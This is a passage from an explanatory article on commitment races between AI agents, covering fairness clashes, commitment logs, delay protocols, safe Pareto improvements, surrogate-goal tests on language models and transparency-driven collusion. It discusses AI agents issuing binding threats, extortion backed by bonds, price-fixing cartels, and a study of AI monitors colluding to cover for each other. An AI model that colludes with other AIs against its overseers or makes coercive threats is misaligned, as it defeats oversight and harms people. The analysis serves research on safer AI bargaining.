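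The danger remains even when both AIs intend to be fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose companies A and B divide 100 machine-hours, every usable hour is worth the same, and A can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each company 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each company the same fraction of the most it could have had, so A gets about 33 hours and B about 67. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand about 117 hours in total, and each sees the other as demanding more than a fair share, which it has committed to punish.

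Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent might make this mistake, because it may commit before it is wise enough to see the problem. People can't bind themselves for life at will, but an AI might do so by changing its own code, so threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, may be more common among AIs. Kokotajlo hopes that an agent that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it couldn't hurt anyone, but he would not count on it. He describes the essay's claims as weakly held.

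A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), argued that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent can refuse to look at its rivals' commitments until it has chosen its own, so no rival gains by committing first. Both sides then choose demands that are likely to be compatible, such as 49% of a pie each. If both ask for 51%, each destroys part of the other's share under a fixed rule, and both end up with 47%. The rule is meant to deter either side from asking for 70% in the hope that the other asks for only 30%.

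Within four days the author had found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses to yield could gain by making an exception for rivals that bound themselves rigidly without knowing about it. Those rivals would have behaved the same way without the exception, so yielding to them avoids a crash and doesn't encourage more of them. But if many agents make this exception, rigid early commitment becomes advantageous again. The author still thinks the destruction rule might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

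### How delay and penalties affect the race

With a log, a crash requires two filings so close together that neither agent has seen the other's. Suppose A and B each file at a random moment within a period T after the bill arrives, unless the other's filing is already visible. If the log takes time d to publish an entry, with d no longer than T, the chance that both bind themselves is

1 − (1 − d/T)².

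When T is an hour, a one-second delay in the log gives about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a crash, and a ten-minute delay gives a 31% chance. If the log takes the full hour, both agents are certain to file. But the first to file earns 4 more than the other, so both have a reason to hurry. If both file within two seconds of the bill's arrival, even a one-second delay gives a 75% chance of a crash.

Faster publication also makes a hasty filing safer for the agent that makes it. Let x be the chance that the rival has already filed unseen. Filing a commitment to insist now yields −9x + 5(1 − x) on average, while waiting and giving way yields 1, so filing has the higher average payoff if x is below 2/7, or about 29%. A slow log may therefore make careful agents hold back, but it doesn't stop careless ones from crashing.

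The penalty for withdrawal, W, matters once both agents have filed and discovered the clash. An agent that withdraws while the other holds firm gets 1 − W instead of −9, so neither will withdraw if W is above 10. If W is below 10, the game is Chicken again. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each holds firm with probability (2 + W)/12.

| Penalty for withdrawal | Chance that each holds firm | Chance of a crash after both have filed |
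|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 83% | 69% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 100% |

A heavy penalty with slow publication is the worst combination. When the penalty is heavy and the log publishes much faster than the agents decide, crashes are rare, but the quicker agent takes 5 and leaves 1 for the slower one. When the penalty is light, filing first gives A only a weak threat, because B can expect A to accept the penalty rather than crash.

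The log can order only what agents file. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to what agents know about each other, not to the clock. If A's past entries show that it always insists, B may give way before A files a new commitment. A public record makes agents easier to predict, so they can gain from a reputation for stubbornness as well as from speed.

### Compulsory delays and batches

The Boomerang protocol is a proposal to give each agent a last chance to catch the steering wheel it has thrown out. With a waiting period of one minute, it would work like this for the repair bill:

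1. A files "I insist" one second after the bill arrives, and B files the same a second later without having seen A's entry. Neither commitment binds yet.
2. Before its minute is up, each agent files its final decision, to confirm or withdraw, inside a cryptographic commitment.
3. Because B filed later, only B may make its decision depend on the other's. It seals "if A confirms, I withdraw", and A seals "I confirm".
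4. Once the waiting period is over, both open their decisions. A's commitment becomes binding and B's lapses.

A earns 5 and B earns 1, instead of each losing 9. The decisions have to stay secret because if an agent could prove early that it would confirm, it would start a new race to do so. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline may therefore cancel the commitment.

The protocol still rewards A for a lead of one second. B could also confirm unconditionally, hoping that A backs down or wanting to look ruthless in later deals. An agent can get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and having a trusted outsider seal it with a random number that nobody else knows. It can also bind itself elsewhere, such as in an ordinary contract.

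A delay gives people time to intervene, but they may not use it. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but chose to trust it.

The log could remove the advantage of a one-second lead by collecting sealed commitments in ten-minute batches, opening each batch at once and treating its commitments as equally early. But every agent in a batch would commit without seeing the others' commitments. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. The log could cancel incompatible demands within a batch, but asking for 60% would then carry no penalty, and both AIs might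 ask again in the next batch. A fine that grows with the overlap between demands would discourage this, but agents would still race to get into an earlier batch.

### Commitments that give way to a better outcome

An agent can add an escape clause to its demand, such as "I insist, but if B also insists and has filed this clause, we split the bill." Two agents with the clause would each earn 3 instead of losing 9. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation, in which programs replace the outcome of their original choices only when it would be poor.

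The clause makes insisting safe against anyone who shares it, so an agent that expects to meet such partners may insist more often. It would then crash more often with agents that lack the clause. The parties also have to agree on the fallback, and A and B may disagree about what split is fair.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids some of this disagreement. It changes how the parties play a game so that nobody ends up worse off, however they would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries whose representatives decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. If both claim it, they go to war and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither claims it, each gets 1.

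The countries can instead tell their representatives to send only a leader, with no army, and to treat a clash of claims as if it still meant a loss of 3. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But a clash now does no harm, and each country actually gets 1. The instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must depend on the other's, or one country could still send its army. A log can publish the instructions, but something else has to make them binding. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that suit a log better, because they are built from promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game.

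For the repair bill, a coin toss to decide who pays would give A and B 3 each on average. But if each expects the other to give way, each hopes for 5 and will refuse the toss. Payments between the two companies don't produce a safe improvement here either, according to Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper, because every outcome except the crash already yields the maximum total of 6. The paper's solution is to bring in an outside investor:

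1. A and B agree to play the game with written moves that have no direct effect. They will really split the bill, then make payments so that each ends up with the profit in the table.
2. If both write "insist", the table gives them −18 in total, although they have really earned 6. They must pay the difference of 24 to whoever holds a certificate.
3. They sell the certificate before they play and share the price.

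If each company insists one time in six, the investor collects $24,000 in one game out of 36 on average, so the certificate is worth about $667. A and B each gain $333 whatever happens. Because the investor profits from a clash, the scheme assumes that the investor cannot influence how A and B play. A and B would also need to deposit the $24,000 in advance, since both would be tempted not to pay.

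The Center on Long-Term Risk lists further ways safe improvements could fail. Agents may demand more because conflict has become less damaging, or insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. An early rigid commitment can also rule out a better arrangement later. In the group's experience, which it calls anecdotal, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

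### What researchers have tested with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals, a kind of safe Pareto improvement, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They knew of no earlier experiments with safe Pareto improvements. A surrogate goal makes an agent care about something harmless so that others can threaten that instead. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats, so an attacker loses nothing by choosing the harmless one.

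Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and answers that in a fresh conversation. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The tests also covered only the target's answers, so it is still unknown whether attackers would switch to the harmless substitute threat.

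Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs were sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive. These results are a reason to test escape clauses against agents that try to exploit them.

### How a public record can help a cartel

Sellers who fix prices also need to know who breaks a promise. In Vending-Bench, an agreed price floor collapsed when one agent undercut it. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a day at a fixed high price and $20 when they compete. A seller that secretly undercuts the other earns $90 a day until the other notices, and then they compete permanently. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each day, keeping to the agreement earns $500 on average. Undercutting earns $270 if the other seller notices after one day, but $528 if the other notices after six. A log that published everyone's prices daily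 would make this cartel stable.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied how much agents must know about each other before they collude. Their main concern is that AI systems meant to check one another might cover for each other instead. They had eight simple programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation represented collusion.

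The researchers varied transparency from 0, where a program received no information about which opponent it faced, to 1, where it received full information. They also varied caution, the minimum probability a program had to assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperated. They then calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

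Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information the programs received. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. These are toy programs, so the thresholds are not forecasts for language models. Some of the results also assume one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

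Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency has no effect on which pure-strategy outcomes are stable if agents can change what they do without changing what others observe. A log that holds only promises comes close to meeting this condition, because it doesn't show what a seller actually charges. Recording actual prices would help an honest partner and a cartel equally.

A market can reduce the risk by publishing less about prices than about quantities. B needs to know immediately how many hours the seller has left, but not what A paid for its hours. In the cartel example, holding back prices for six days would make undercutting profitable again. But customers would find it harder to compare offers, and a determined cartel could keep its own private log.

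### Threats backed by a bond

A bond can also make an extortion threat more credible. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a shop leaves the market. If the shop stays, the competitor gains nothing by spending the money, so the shop may not believe the threat. Now suppose the competitor has posted a $150 bond that it forfeits if the shop stays and the advertisements don't run. Backing down would then cost it $50 more than carrying out the threat.

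The shop could publish its own binding refusal first, which starts another race. If each side commits before seeing the other's commitment, the competitor pays for the advertisements and the shop suffers the damage.

The rule that only the promisee can release a promise gives some protection. If the competitor makes its promise to the shop, the shop can release it and the bond no longer matters. The competitor therefore has to name another promisee who would be unwilling to release the promise even when carrying out the threat would be pointless. A log's rules could forbid bonds for promises to harm someone who isn't a party to them. But somebody would have to read the entries to enforce this, and a threat can look like an ordinary order for advertising.
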